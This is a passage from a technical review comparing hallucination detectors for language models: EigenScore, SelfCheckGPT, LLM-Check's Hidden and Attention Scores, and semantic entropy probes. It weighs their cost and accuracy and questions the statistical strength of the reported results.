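*Semantic Volume* leaves EigenScore out of its main tables, so its results don't show whether hidden states help enough to justify extracting them. OpenHalDet gives better evidence because it runs EigenScore and several text-based scores on the same five samples. On question answering, the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT beats EigenScore for all four models, by 0.4 to 10.9 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors, however, because SelfCheckGPT compares the graded answer with each sample, while EigenScore measures only the spread of the samples.

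None of these studies reports a direct test. Such a test would use the same samples and formula throughout and change only the vectors, taking them in turn from the model's own hidden states, another open model's hidden states and a sentence encoder. It would also have to scale all the vectors to the same length, because α affects long and short vectors differently.

There is no strong theoretical reason to expect the model's own vectors to work better than an outside encoder's. The hidden states may contain information about whether an answer is true, but EigenScore uses only the inner products between them. For a fixed question, the answer's text determines each vector, and an outside encoder can read the same text. The model's own states would work better only if the distances between them were more informative than the distances between the encoder's vectors. This is possible, but the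 earlier paraphrase test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mixed results. The sentence model's largest eigenvalues matched the meanings better, while the hidden states left less in the small eigenvalues that a log-determinant magnifies.

### Detectors that need only one answer

The larger saving comes from not sampling at all. LLM-Check runs a finished answer through a language model once and computes scores from the model's internal data. One of them, the Hidden Score, closely resembles EigenScore but uses the tokens of one text in place of ten answers. If the prompt and answer together have $m$ tokens, and $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$ are the singular values of the matrix of their hidden states, then

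$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

This is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of the tokens' Gram matrix, without EigenScore's centring or regulariser.

Another, the Attention Score, uses the model's attention maps, which are tables of how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. A token can't draw on later ones, so everything above the table's diagonal is zero, and the determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries. The score is the average of their logarithms, which takes almost no time to compute. On the passages with marked errors, Sriramanan and colleagues found:

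| Method | Seconds per passage | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | 97.64 | 59.0 |
| Hidden Score | 2.72 | 58.4 |
| Attention Score | 0.22 | 72.3 |

The speed advantage is clear, but the accuracy is uncertain. The published rates imply only 334 passages, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about three points. The Attention Score also varies a lot from layer to layer, and the 72.3% in the table is its result at layer 21. If the researchers picked that layer using the same passages, that figure is too high. On summaries written by Llama-2-7b itself, the Attention Score reached only 54.2% and the Hidden Score 54.1%.

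Kossen and colleagues instead train a simple classifier, which they call a semantic entropy probe, to predict from one hidden state whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. To build the training set, they generate one answer per question and save a hidden state, then draw ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy. The training set needs no labels for right and wrong answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, but it is then slightly less accurate.

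The probe seems to respond to the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages. On types of questions that were not in their training data, probes detected hallucinations better than classifiers trained directly on right and wrong answers, by an average of 2.2 to 10.5 points depending on the model and answer length. The probes did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

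Building the training set takes about as much compute as running semantic entropy on the same number of questions. A probe trained on 2,000 questions starts to save compute overall after roughly 2,000 uses, provided that the new questions are similar enough to the training questions for it to keep working. It still requires hidden states, so it can't be used on closed models. And because it is trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect probe would give a low score to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.
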